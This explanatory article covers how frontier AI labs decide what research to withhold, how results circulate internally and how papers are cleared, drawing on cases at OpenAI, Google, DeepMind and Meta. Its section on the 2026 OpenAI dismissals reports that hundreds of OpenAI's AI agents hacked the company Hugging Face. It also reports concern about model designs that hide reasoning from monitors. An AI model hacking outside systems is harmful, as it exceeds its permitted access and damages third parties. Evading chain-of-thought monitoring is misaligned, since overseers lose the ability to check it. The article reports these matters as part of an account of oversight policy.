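# Confidential research and publication clearance in frontier AI labs

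## What frontier AI labs keep to themselves and why

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Researchers at these companies publish some of their experiments as papers, and the rest stay inside the company. What is left out matters to anyone who reads the papers to learn how modern AI works or to decide what to study next.

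An internal result is a research finding that some of a lab's staff know but the lab has not published. In a typical case, an engineer tries a new mix of training text, sees the model get better at arithmetic, and posts a chart of the scores in a company chat channel. A chart showing no improvement is also an internal result, and it may save a colleague weeks of work.

Publication clearance is the internal review that a paper, post or talk must pass before staff may release it. A chemist at a drug company goes through a similar review when she sends her conference slides to the legal department.

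Research taste is a researcher's judgement, before doing the work, of which problems and methods will be fruitful. A doctoral supervisor uses it when she tells a student to drop two of his three project ideas before anyone has run an experiment on them. People acquire taste largely by seeing how earlier research choices turned out, so who can develop it depends on who has access to those results.

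### From open to selective publication

In June 2017, eight researchers working at Google published *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which described the Transformer, the neural network design behind most later language models. The paper gave readers nearly everything they needed to repeat the work, including the learning-rate formula and a link to the code. It also included a table of variants, from which readers could see which parts of the design mattered. Cutting the model to a single "attention head" lowered its score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 0.9 points, while replacing the hand-designed encoding of word positions with a learned one changed almost nothing.

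OpenAI was also publishing freely at the time, but its founders had expected that to end. On 2 January 2016, within weeks of the company's launch, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that it was "totally OK to not share the science" later on. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". He also argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. The site Internal Tech Emails reproduces the message. OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 in response to a lawsuit from Musk. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) covers the dispute.

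OpenAI stated this expectation publicly in its Charter, a short statement of principles from the spring of 2018. Clark (2018), testifying to Congress for OpenAI on 18 April, attached it as a recently published document. In the Charter, OpenAI said that it was publishing most of its research "today" but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. It did not mention competitors as a reason to publish less. That same year, OpenAI deleted a line about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities" from its mission statement, as Simon Willison found by comparing the statements year by year.

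The first real test was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI released a paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, impersonation and spam (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure it was right. OpenAI released a larger version in May and gave selected partners the largest ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that staging the release left time to weigh risks and benefits between model sizes.

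Opinion outside the company was split on OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, while *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made the case for release, saying that this side had received little thoughtful input. Within about six months, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter item from that summer, and two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling had also replicated it. OpenAI released the full model later that year as the last stage of its plan, after others had released larger ones.

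Withholding the weights, data and code gave OpenAI a lead of some months. The paper still described the idea, which was to train a known design at a larger scale on filtered web text, so anyone could copy it. A lab that wanted a longer lead would have to withhold the description as well.

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), OpenAI declined to give further details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. It said it planned to share more technical details with some third parties.

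The withholding reached into the results OpenAI did report. The company had predicted GPT-4's final loss, its average error in guessing the next token (a word or piece of a word), from models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. It fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C is training compute and c is the error that would remain however much compute one added. OpenAI printed no values for a, b or c. It plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own, and it measured the loss on its private codebase. Readers learn that the prediction came out well. They cannot check it, and they cannot use the curve to plan a training run of their own.

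| | Transformer, June 2017 | GPT-2, February 2019 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Full description | Transformer, scaled up from the earlier GPT | "Transformer-style", no more |
| Parameters | 65 million and 213 million | 1.5 billion | Withheld |
| Training data | Named public translation datasets | Collection method described (8 million web pages, found through Reddit links); dataset withheld | Publicly available and licensed data, no more |
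| Hardware and training time | 8 GPUs for 12 hours or 3.5 days | Not in the announcement | Withheld |
| Training code | Published | Withheld | Withheld |

Three landmark documents from two companies are too few to establish a statistical trend, and GPT-4 was a commercial product, while the Transformer paper reported a research model. The labs also kept publishing. Fox Business, in its 2023 report *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, counted several hundred AI studies from Google since 2019 and 161 papers in OpenAI's archive. The practice that emerged is better described as selective release, in which a result's chance of being published depends on its content or its value to rivals.

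### Four motives for withholding

Labs seldom explain why they withheld a particular paper. One way to distinguish the possible motives is to consider which papers each motive would lead a lab to withhold.

One reason labs keep research confidential is to protect an advantage over rivals. A lab with this motive withholds whatever a competitor could easily copy, such as training recipes, data mixtures and ways to cut costs, and the better a method works, the less likely the lab is to publish it. It also has reason to hide well-documented dead ends, because a rival that doesn't know about them may spend money exploring them. The secrecy should end once the information has lost its competitive value. Google's 2023 policy fits this pattern. Fox Business, relaying a Washington Post story based on people familiar with the meeting, reported that Google would hold papers back until it had had the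 chance to use their findings in products. Under such a policy the topic of a paper would hardly matter, and even a safety technique would be withheld if it made a chatbot more pleasant to use.

Some labs withhold research because they fear misuse, and others because they fear speeding up AI progress in general. A lab that fears misuse withholds whatever could be misused, such as a trained model, but can publish the idea behind it, which is roughly what OpenAI did with GPT-2. A lab that fears speeding up progress has to withhold the idea too. Anthropic stated this second fear most plainly in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), posted in the same month as the GPT-4 report. It sorted its research into "capabilities" (making models better or more efficient across the board), "alignment capabilities" (training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (finding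 out whether such methods work). Anthropic wrote "We generally don't publish this kind of work" about capabilities research, explaining that it did not want to advance the rate of capabilities progress. It had likewise held back a whole model, training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and using it for safety research, then deploying it once the gap to the public state of the art had narrowed.

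Capabilities results are also the ones rivals would most like to have, so for most papers commercial caution and fear of acceleration would lead a lab to the same decision about publishing. In *Anthropic*, a critical note on the statement, Andy Matuschak objected that the statement never discusses the incentives of the founders, funders or employees, which he expects to push strongly towards acceleration. Papers for which the two motives would lead to different decisions are more informative. Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles, although the company places it in a category of work that it describes as often economically valuable. A firm that cared only about its lead would probably have kept the method secret. This is some evidence for Anthropic's account, but it is only one paper, and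 publishing it also won the company attention.

Legal and security duties affect what labs disclose about data more than anything else. Fox Business pointed out that labs could be liable for copyrighted material in their training data, and a detailed description of a dataset would help a plaintiff. Contracts with data suppliers, privacy law and unrepaired security flaws also give labs reasons to withhold details. A lab acting on these duties would more often redact specific information before publication than refuse a whole paper. It would withhold details of datasets even for old models that no rival would copy, but it would have no particular objection to publishing an algorithm. OpenAI's single vague phrase about GPT-4's data is consistent with these duties, but the company gave only competition and safety as its reasons, and competition would explain the vagueness equally well.

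A lab that withholds research to protect its reputation would delay a paper that reports bias or a security weakness in its own product, but release one that used the same method and found nothing wrong. By contrast, a lab that worries about the harm its models might do has good reason to tell others about their flaws. Unsurprisingly, no lab in the documents above says it withholds research to protect its reputation. Evidence of that motive is more likely to be found in the rules that reviewers apply, such as those at Google, DeepMind and Meta.

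A lab can have several motives for secrecy at once, and it can give different reasons to different audiences. In 2023 Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research so openly, because artificial general intelligence would be so potent. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI had listed competition first among its reasons for withholding details.

### Why labs publish at all

Labs have many reasons to keep their research secret, so their decision to publish any of it needs explaining. Hicks (1995) gives the classic explanation in *Published papers, tacit competencies and corporate management*. Much of what a research group knows is tacit know-how that its members have but that no paper contains. Researchers in different organisations barter this know-how with people who have something to offer in return. Hicks argued that firms publish to signal that they hold such knowledge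 and to build the technical reputation they need to take part in the exchange.

Later research has added to the list of reasons firms publish. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 studies and found that 35.4% discussed access to outside knowledge, 33.5% attracting and keeping researchers, 26.8% reputation, 20.7% patent strategy and 17.1% help in selling products. These percentages count studies, so they don't measure how much each reason matters to firms.

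Sutskever's email is unusually direct evidence about recruitment from inside a frontier lab. Many scientists want to publish and will give up something to do so, so a firm that forbids it may have to pay them more. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) models disclosure as a bargain between the scientist and the employer. Beyond recruitment, publications can help a firm commercialise a technology and can lift its share price, according to the business school IESE's summary of a study by Baruffaldi, Simeth and Wehrheim.

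Publishing also lets a lab influence the standards others use. OpenAI released its software for building and running model tests alongside GPT-4. It also wrote that it hoped registering performance predictions before large training runs would become a common goal in the field. If other groups adopt both, they will measure progress the way OpenAI does.

The GPT-2 release shows how a lab can gain from outside research. In May 2019 OpenAI published a dataset of GPT-2 outputs, about 250,000 samples for each model and setting, so that outside researchers could study bias and ways of detecting machine-written text. Such work costs the lab little and answers questions it would otherwise have to pay its own staff to answer. Rotolo and colleagues call it "collateral research". They add that academics may exclude a firm's researchers from their networks if the firm uses academics' work without sharing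 its own.

How far these findings apply to AI is uncertain. Most of the firm-level studies in the review cover a single industry, typically pharmaceuticals, biotechnology or chemicals, where a patent can protect a drug after the research is published. A method for training language models is harder to protect because a rival can use it undetected in its own data centre. The older literature may therefore overstate what a frontier lab gains by being open.

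A lab can get most of these benefits without publishing everything, or even its best work. Recruits and academic partners judge it by the papers it publishes, and a moderate number of good ones may be enough to impress them. According to Hicks, each paper also advertises knowledge that the firm has left out of it.

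## How unpublished results circulate inside a lab

A lab that keeps a finding out of its papers still needs its own staff to learn about it. In public science, referees check a paper, later authors cite it, libraries keep it, and its byline shows whom to credit. Researchers inside a frontier lab have to check, cite, store and credit unpublished work through chat messages, memos, talks and shared code.

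Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) describes how unpublished results circulated inside that company. He joined OpenAI in May 2024 and posted the essay three weeks after leaving. He mainly worked on launching Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so he saw the training of large models up close but did not run it himself.

### From a chat post to a training run

At OpenAI, the engineer whose new data mix improved a model's arithmetic would post her chart, settings and code in Slack, a workplace chat program. French-Owen received about ten emails in his entire time there and regularly saw senior executives join Slack discussions. A chart in a well-read channel can therefore reach the people who allocate computing power on the day she makes it, while publishing it in a journal would take months.

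A researcher's quick post works when her readers are teammates who already know the background, such as which earlier model she compared against and how much scores vary between runs. A reader in another department doesn't, and may mistake a lucky run for a discovery. The usual remedy is a memo that supplies the background, but memos take time. *Meta goes into lockdown* (Heath, 2021) reprints a post in which Andrew Bosworth, a senior Meta executive, recalled advising colleagues to write with complete context as their audience grew. Bosworth conceded that the extra effort makes people write less often and less candidly.

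Researchers also present some results in internal talks. Meta's annual research summit for employees had 70 approved talks in 2021, about as many as a small academic conference. Listeners at such an event can ask about exact settings and failed runs, which a speaker at a public conference might have to leave out.

If the result looks useful, another team may try to reproduce it. OpenAI keeps its code in one giant shared repository, so the second team can probably rerun the arithmetic experiment without asking the engineer for anything. Academics often can't do this. But the second team also inherits her mistakes. If some of the test questions had slipped into her training text, a rerun with the same files would show the same false improvement. A team that reaches the result with its own code and data provides a better check. French-Owen noticed that similar but unconnected teams at OpenAI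 often converged on the same ideas.

The last step is adoption. According to French-Owen, most ideas start as small experiments, and the promising ones go into a bigger training run. He thought the best research managers were those who could connect many separate efforts and combine them in such a run. Adoption is a demanding test in one respect, because the lab commits a lot of expensive computing to the idea. But a large run combines many changes. If the new model is better at arithmetic, the cause may be the engineer's data mix or a colleague's change to the learning rate. Separating them takes an ablation, which means training the model again with one change removed, and few teams can afford that at full scale. So a method can become standard in a lab before anyone has tested it alone in a large model.

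| Purpose | Public science | Inside a lab | Weak point inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Referees and independent groups | Comments, reruns, adoption in a large run | Critics share the lab's code and assumptions |
| Credit | Authorship and citation | Standing with managers, promotion | Other employers cannot see it |
| Tracing ideas | Reference lists | Links between posts, history of code changes | Nobody has to cite an earlier post |
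| Archiving | Fixed versions in libraries | Searchable chat, documents and code | Access depends on current permissions |

Labs still seem to credit researchers fairly well for results they don't publish. French-Owen wrote that OpenAI had historically promoted people mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out, even when they were poor at presentations or office politics. Dated chat posts also let anyone check who had an idea first.

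Archiving is harder. OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 during French-Owen's year there, and by the end about 70% of his colleagues had arrived after him. Most of the staff had therefore missed the discussions of early 2024 and could search for them only if they knew what to look for. Failed experiments are especially easy to lose, and academic journals neglect them too. French-Owen observed that researchers tend to ignore problems they think are boring or solved, so an engineer whose data mix fails has little reason to write a careful memo about it.

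### Need-to-know groups

Every colleague who can read a result can leak it. A need-to-know group is a set of employees who may discuss a project closed to their colleagues. French-Owen described OpenAI as very secretive, with separate permissions for each of its several Slack workspaces and even tighter control over revenue and spending figures.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its internal security, and had sped up that work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January. According to the newspaper, when OpenAI was developing o1 in 2024, employees on the project had to check that a colleague belonged to the same "tent" before discussing the model in shared parts of the office.

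A simple calculation shows why managers find such groups attractive. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has the same small chance p of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people leaks it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, a secret known to 3,000 people leaks with a probability of about 95%, and a secret known to 50 people with a probability of about 5%. But sharing a result with fewer colleagues also makes it less likely that someone will find an error in it. If each reader has a one-in-a-hundred chance of spotting a particular error, 500 readers will almost certainly find it, while 50 readers will find it about 40% of the time.

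These figures are invented, and real colleagues are not interchangeable. A group with the right three experts loses little by excluding everyone else, but managers have to choose the members before anyone knows what the error is, so they can't know who would spot it.

Meta tried something similar in 2021, after Frances Haugen left with thousands of internal documents that became the basis for critical stories in The Wall Street Journal and elsewhere. Haugen had worked in the company's Integrity department, which studies and reduces harms such as fake accounts and hate speech. Heath reported that in October Meta introduced a list of just over 6,000 people in Integrity and related departments who could automatically join private Integrity groups on Workplace, the company's internal version of Facebook. Everyone else had to apply through a form. Several employees pointed out that the system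 would not have stopped Haugen, because she was working in Integrity when she collected the documents.

Meta also began giving research an extra review before employees could share it with one another. Ten of the 70 talks at the November summit went through a second, stricter review after the company had already approved them. Days before the event, Meta's legal and communications staff removed a talk about how researchers can cope when their employer constantly receives bad press. Another talk, on efforts against hate speech and bullying, was also dropped. Senior leaders, including the policy and communications chief Nick Clegg, asked for further reviews of Integrity reports before staff shared them even in private groups. Managers told some researchers to separate what their data could support from opinion. Meta did this to limit the risk from leaks, though a journal referee might well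 ask for the same. The two talks were more likely dropped to protect the company's reputation than to keep information from rivals, since neither subject seems especially useful to a competitor.

Bosworth defended the closed groups on other grounds. Meta had grown from 17,000 full-time employees at the end of 2016 to over 68,000, and he argued that people were less likely to come across something useful as the volume of posts rose. Members of a closed group share a background, so they can write briefly and frankly. He said anyone else with a good reason could ask for access. His argument about volume is persuasive, but his answer about access is weaker, because people cannot request a result they do not know exists.

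Most of the employees whose comments Heath read disapproved of the change. A senior engineer warned that the rest of the company already understood too little about Integrity's work and would now understand less. Another thought that disillusioned, partly informed staff might leak more. Matt Perault, a former policy director at the company, called the restrictions prudent but expected them to make decisions worse.

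Frontier labs have more to protect than Meta's Integrity department did, and spying is a current concern. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentioned the recent arrest of a man for allegedly bugging discussions in an OpenAI meeting room. Need-to-know groups cannot prevent bugging, but they limit what a listener in any one room can learn.

The harms of this secrecy are difficult to measure. French-Owen saw three or four prototypes of Codex before the company settled on one, and about half a dozen code libraries for jobs such as managing queues. He attributed the duplication to a culture in which people start projects without asking permission, so these examples are weak evidence about the effects of secrecy. Closed groups would still make such duplication harder to notice, since a team cannot see that another group is working on the same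 problem. They can also leave employees poorly informed about their employer. French-Owen regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it to staff.

### The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after an inquiry into a leak about the design of its models. The Wall Street Journal reconstructed the events later that month in an article that Mint carried.

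The dispute grew out of a technical question about monitoring reasoning models. A reasoning model works through a problem in a written scratchpad called its chain of thought, which staff can read to check for misbehavior. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that AI companies should preserve this ability. Their co-authors included Wang and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. By the summer of 2026, people in the industry were discussing new architectures, or internal designs, that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. Such a model might be more capable and harder to monitor.

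Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid that change. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel of about two dozen OpenAI staff, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Because it called for an agreement between companies, people outside OpenAI also needed to read it. Balesni said that he had OpenAI's authorisation to speak to Greenblatt about the proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it with him.

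In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, an AI software company. OpenAI agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, investigate. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team working with METR, which hired Greenblatt as a contractor. Korbak said that he and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

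On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful and revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating a leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

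Model architectures are among a lab's most valuable secrets. When Anthropic agreed that October to give METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees, it excluded architectures because of the high risk of leaks.

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote in a 9 October statement, reproduced by Financial Express in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found a breach going beyond what the researchers had described in public. They added that they generally keep employment matters private, that critical debate about safety happens at the company every day, and that they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team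 members*). It also said that each of the three had violated policy more than once, and that the mishandling extended beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

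Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they leaked anything. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (2026), a letter to the company's safety committees, they wrote that they did not know who had spoken to The Information and had no motive to leak, because the article had damaged their efforts to negotiate limits across companies. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, also denied being the source.

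Each of the three reported hearing a different reason from OpenAI. Korbak said the company told him, without details and never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job. Balesni said he heard he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had given away company secrets. Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, but did not say publicly what Wang had done wrong.

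Korbak went further in a post quoted by The Indian Express in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), saying he believed OpenAI had dismissed him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. The evidence for this is circumstantial. The three were outspoken, but so were many colleagues. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition that summer for slower development of the most advanced AI. Korbak and Balesni differed from these colleagues in how closely they worked with people outside the company, which is consistent with either side's account.

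Whether the dismissals were fair depends largely on how clear the rules were in August. OpenAI calls its policies clear. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies while the work went on. These descriptions could both be accurate if OpenAI had an old, clear rule against sharing secrets but had not settled its rules on how to talk to an auditor. Outsiders have no good basis for judging the dismissals without the text of the policies, the investigators' findings and information on how OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal with people outside the company.

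The researchers' claim about fear among their former colleagues could be true even if OpenAI had sound reasons for the dismissals. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but the effect he describes is plausible, because an employee who cannot tell which messages to an outside auditor might get her fired will be tempted to send none. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out exactly how staff may work with external safety organisations, and the company said it agreed with their recommendations.

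In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, as Silicon reported in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner disputed the charge and said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal. Researchers regularly show drafts to people elsewhere to get criticism, but at an AI lab this can get them fired.

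The dispute soon reached politicians. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers at the company. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its relationship with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. All three researchers still regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's September promise of access like an employee's, as Zvi wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The assessors cannot read the company's Slack, where, in French-Owen's experience, almost all of its internal communication took place.

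## How a paper is cleared for publication

Researchers at frontier labs can share results with colleagues in minutes, but they need their employer's approval to present them at a conference, which can take months. Lawyers, managers and press officers each check the draft for different problems, and for some topics they expect researchers to contact them before starting the work.

Outsiders know about publication clearance mainly from internal pages that reporters saw and from interviews with staff. The table below combines evidence from several companies, so it does not describe any one lab's rules. "Documented" means that reporters saw the rule or employees described it to them. "Inferred" means that the approval step probably exists, because a lab with the stated aims would need one.

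| Gate | Who decides | What they look for | What can happen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early classification | Research leads, after advice from legal, policy and public relations staff | A sensitive subject, or value to rivals | The project goes ahead, changes or stops | Consultation documented at Google (2020); DeepMind classes some papers as "strategic" (2025); who has the final say is inferred |
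| Manager's approval | Managers and senior colleagues | Whether publishing is worthwhile | Release, edit or refusal | Documented at DeepMind (2025) |
| Trade secrets and patents | Legal staff (inferred) | Details that a rival could copy; inventions to patent first | Edit or delay | Trade-secret check documented at Google; patent check inferred |
| Safety or sensitive topics | Legal, policy and safety staff | Possible misuse, legal risk, political trouble | Edit, delay or refusal | Sensitive topics documented at Google (2020); a safety gate inferred from Anthropic's stated policy on capabilities research |
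| Communications | Public relations staff and senior managers | Tone, and mentions of the company's products | Edit | Documented at Google (2020), and at Meta for internal talks (2021) |
| Embargo | Lab leadership (inferred) | Whether rivals could still profit from the result | Delay | Documented at DeepMind (2025) |
| Appeal | More senior management | Whether an earlier reviewer was right | Any of the above | Inferred |

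The timing of a review matters a lot. If a reviewer blocks a finished paper, the lab still has the result, but an objection at the classification stage may stop the research before it produces one.

Some reviewers are easy to satisfy. A trade-secret lawyer may only want one number deleted. A patent lawyer typically asks only for a few weeks to file an application, because in most countries a company cannot patent an invention it has already described in public.

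Each extra reviewer still lowers the odds of release. Suppose that five reviewers each approve 90% of the papers they see and judge independently of one another. The share of papers that gets past all five is

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

In this hypothetical example, about four papers in ten would fail, even though none of the five reviewers would consider themselves strict. The real share is probably smaller, because reviewers often ask for changes instead of refusing and tend to object to the same papers.

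A researcher who disagrees with a reviewer can argue her case inside the company but has few other options. Unlike an academic, who can send a rejected paper to another journal, she needs her own employer's clearance to publish.

### Google's sensitive topics review

In June 2020, according to three employees, Google began asking its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying certain subjects. Dave and Dastin described the rule for Reuters that December, using internal webpages, correspondence and interviews. Eight current and former employees told them that the new process was in addition to the standard review, which checks papers for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Google declined to comment.

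The internal pages listed dozens of sensitive topics, including China, Israel, religion, COVID-19, insurance, self-driving vehicles, face analysis, content recommendation systems, and the sorting of people by race, gender or politics. Any study of bias in Google's own services also counted as sensitive. According to one page, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

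Reuters found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light. The best documented is a study of recommendation systems, which choose what users see next on services like YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. The authors later reported that they had removed all references to Google products. The draft had raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and too little diversity of content, while the published version says these systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The paper also appeared without credit to the Google researchers, and Reuters could not determine why.

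A paper on understanding foreign languages changed less. According to one source, the authors softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes after reviewers asked them to. In the published text, they still mention having to "review and fix inaccurate translations", but not in the sentence that names Google Translate.

Reviewers also sent more than 100 emails about a paper showing that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. A person familiar with the matter said the draft explained how this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. The authors removed the legal discussion, and Google published the rest, including the finding.

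Google published all three papers, and readers of the final versions could not tell what the reviewers had changed. Some edits did more harm than others. An engineer can leave out an opinion on European law without misstating her experiment, but turning a warning about recommendation systems into praise for what they can do changes the paper's message.

Four staff researchers told Reuters that they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of potential harms. One of them, the senior scientist Margaret Mitchell, warned that blocking papers for reasons other than scientific quality would be censorship. Jeff Dean, the Google senior vice president responsible for its research, pointed out that its scientists had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. That makes it hard to argue that Google was suppressing the whole subject, but it doesn't show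 whether the wording of any paper was changed.

The dispute became public that same month, when Timnit Gebru, who had led a 12-person AI ethics team with Mitchell, left the company. Gebru said Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper arguing that AI that mimics language could disadvantage marginalised groups. Google said it had accepted her resignation and brought it forward. Dean said the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics review.

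A journal referee might well make Dean's complaint and ask the authors to add the missing discussion, but by Gebru's account, Google forbade publication. Dean also said that Google was improving its paper review because too many checks can become cumbersome. This would help authors who were tired of writing emails, but it would not resolve Mitchell's objection to the grounds on which reviewers could stop a paper, however quickly they decided.

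### Google puts products before papers

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Dean told Google's research division at a quarterly meeting that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. He gave this as the reason for the policy of putting products before papers. The Washington Post reported his remarks that May, relying on two people with knowledge of the meeting. It wrote that Dean had previously run his department like a university. Slashdot reproduces part of the report.

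Under Dean's rule, a researcher can't publish a method until it is used in a product, so she has to wait for a product team that may have no interest in it. With a six-month embargo, she would know when she could submit. Read literally, the rule blocks publication of any method Google never uses, including most failed experiments. It is also unclear when a training method counts as part of a product, since customers see only the finished model. Google presumably made exceptions for theory and basic science, because otherwise it would have had little left to publish.

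### DeepMind's tougher vetting

Google merged its Brain research team into DeepMind, its London-based AI lab, in 2023. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Seven current and former research scientists described a tougher vetting process and more bureaucracy, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) that DeepMind considered "strategic" had to wait six months. Two people said researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

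Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release papers with ideas that competitors could exploit and papers that made Google's Gemini model look bad next to others. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the lab held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

DeepMind might hide a useful training method to stay ahead, but that motive does not explain its silence about OpenAI's weaknesses, which a competitor might be glad to see in print. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* attributes the silence to a wish not to appear hostile. DeepMind may also have feared that OpenAI would reply with a paper about Gemini. Withholding unflattering comparisons is the clearest sign of a reputational motive at a frontier lab, because a rival learns very little from a table of test scores about how to build a better model.

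DeepMind replied that it still shared a great deal of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to the merger with Brain. The reply confirms the main point of the report, but the details about blocked papers still depend on former employees, some of whom said they left because of the restrictions. All the accounts here go back to the same newspaper article. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind also lost staff to rival labs as it tightened its rules.

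The chief executive of the startup Iris.ai warned in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation* (2025) that the restrictions would stifle innovation. A six-month delay seems unlikely to do that by itself, but refusals to publish could, if DeepMind refused many good papers and no other group found the same results.

### Meta adds a review for FAIR

FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, had a reputation for openness, and much of its software is free to use. In autumn 2025 The Information reported that Meta now required an additional review before FAIR could publish. Two people confirmed the change, and six said that some members saw it as a restriction on their previous freedom. Meta had pushed FAIR for much of the year to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR in 2013,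 was bothered enough to muse to colleagues about resigning as its chief scientist, according to two of the sources.

Heise online's *FAIR* quotes a Meta spokesperson telling The Information that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". This denial is compatible with the report, because a company can add a reviewer, ask for cuts and hold a paper for months without preventing its publication. Meta's statement would be false only if it had refused a paper outright or delayed one until its authors gave up.

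| | Google, 2020 | Google, 2023 | DeepMind, 2025 | Meta (FAIR), 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting on sensitive topics | Product first, paper afterwards | Tougher vetting; six months' wait for "strategic" papers | One more review before publication |
| Papers most affected | Bias, politics, harms of Google's services | Anything useful in a product | Ideas rivals could use; poor results for Gemini; flaws in OpenAI's models | FAIR's research generally |
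| Basis | Internal pages and messages; eight employees on how the process works | Two people | Seven scientists, of whom three described the blocked papers | Two people on the rule, six on the reaction |
| Company's reply, where known | Declined to comment on the report; Dean defended its record | — | Still publishes a lot; policy has changed | Has not prevented publication |
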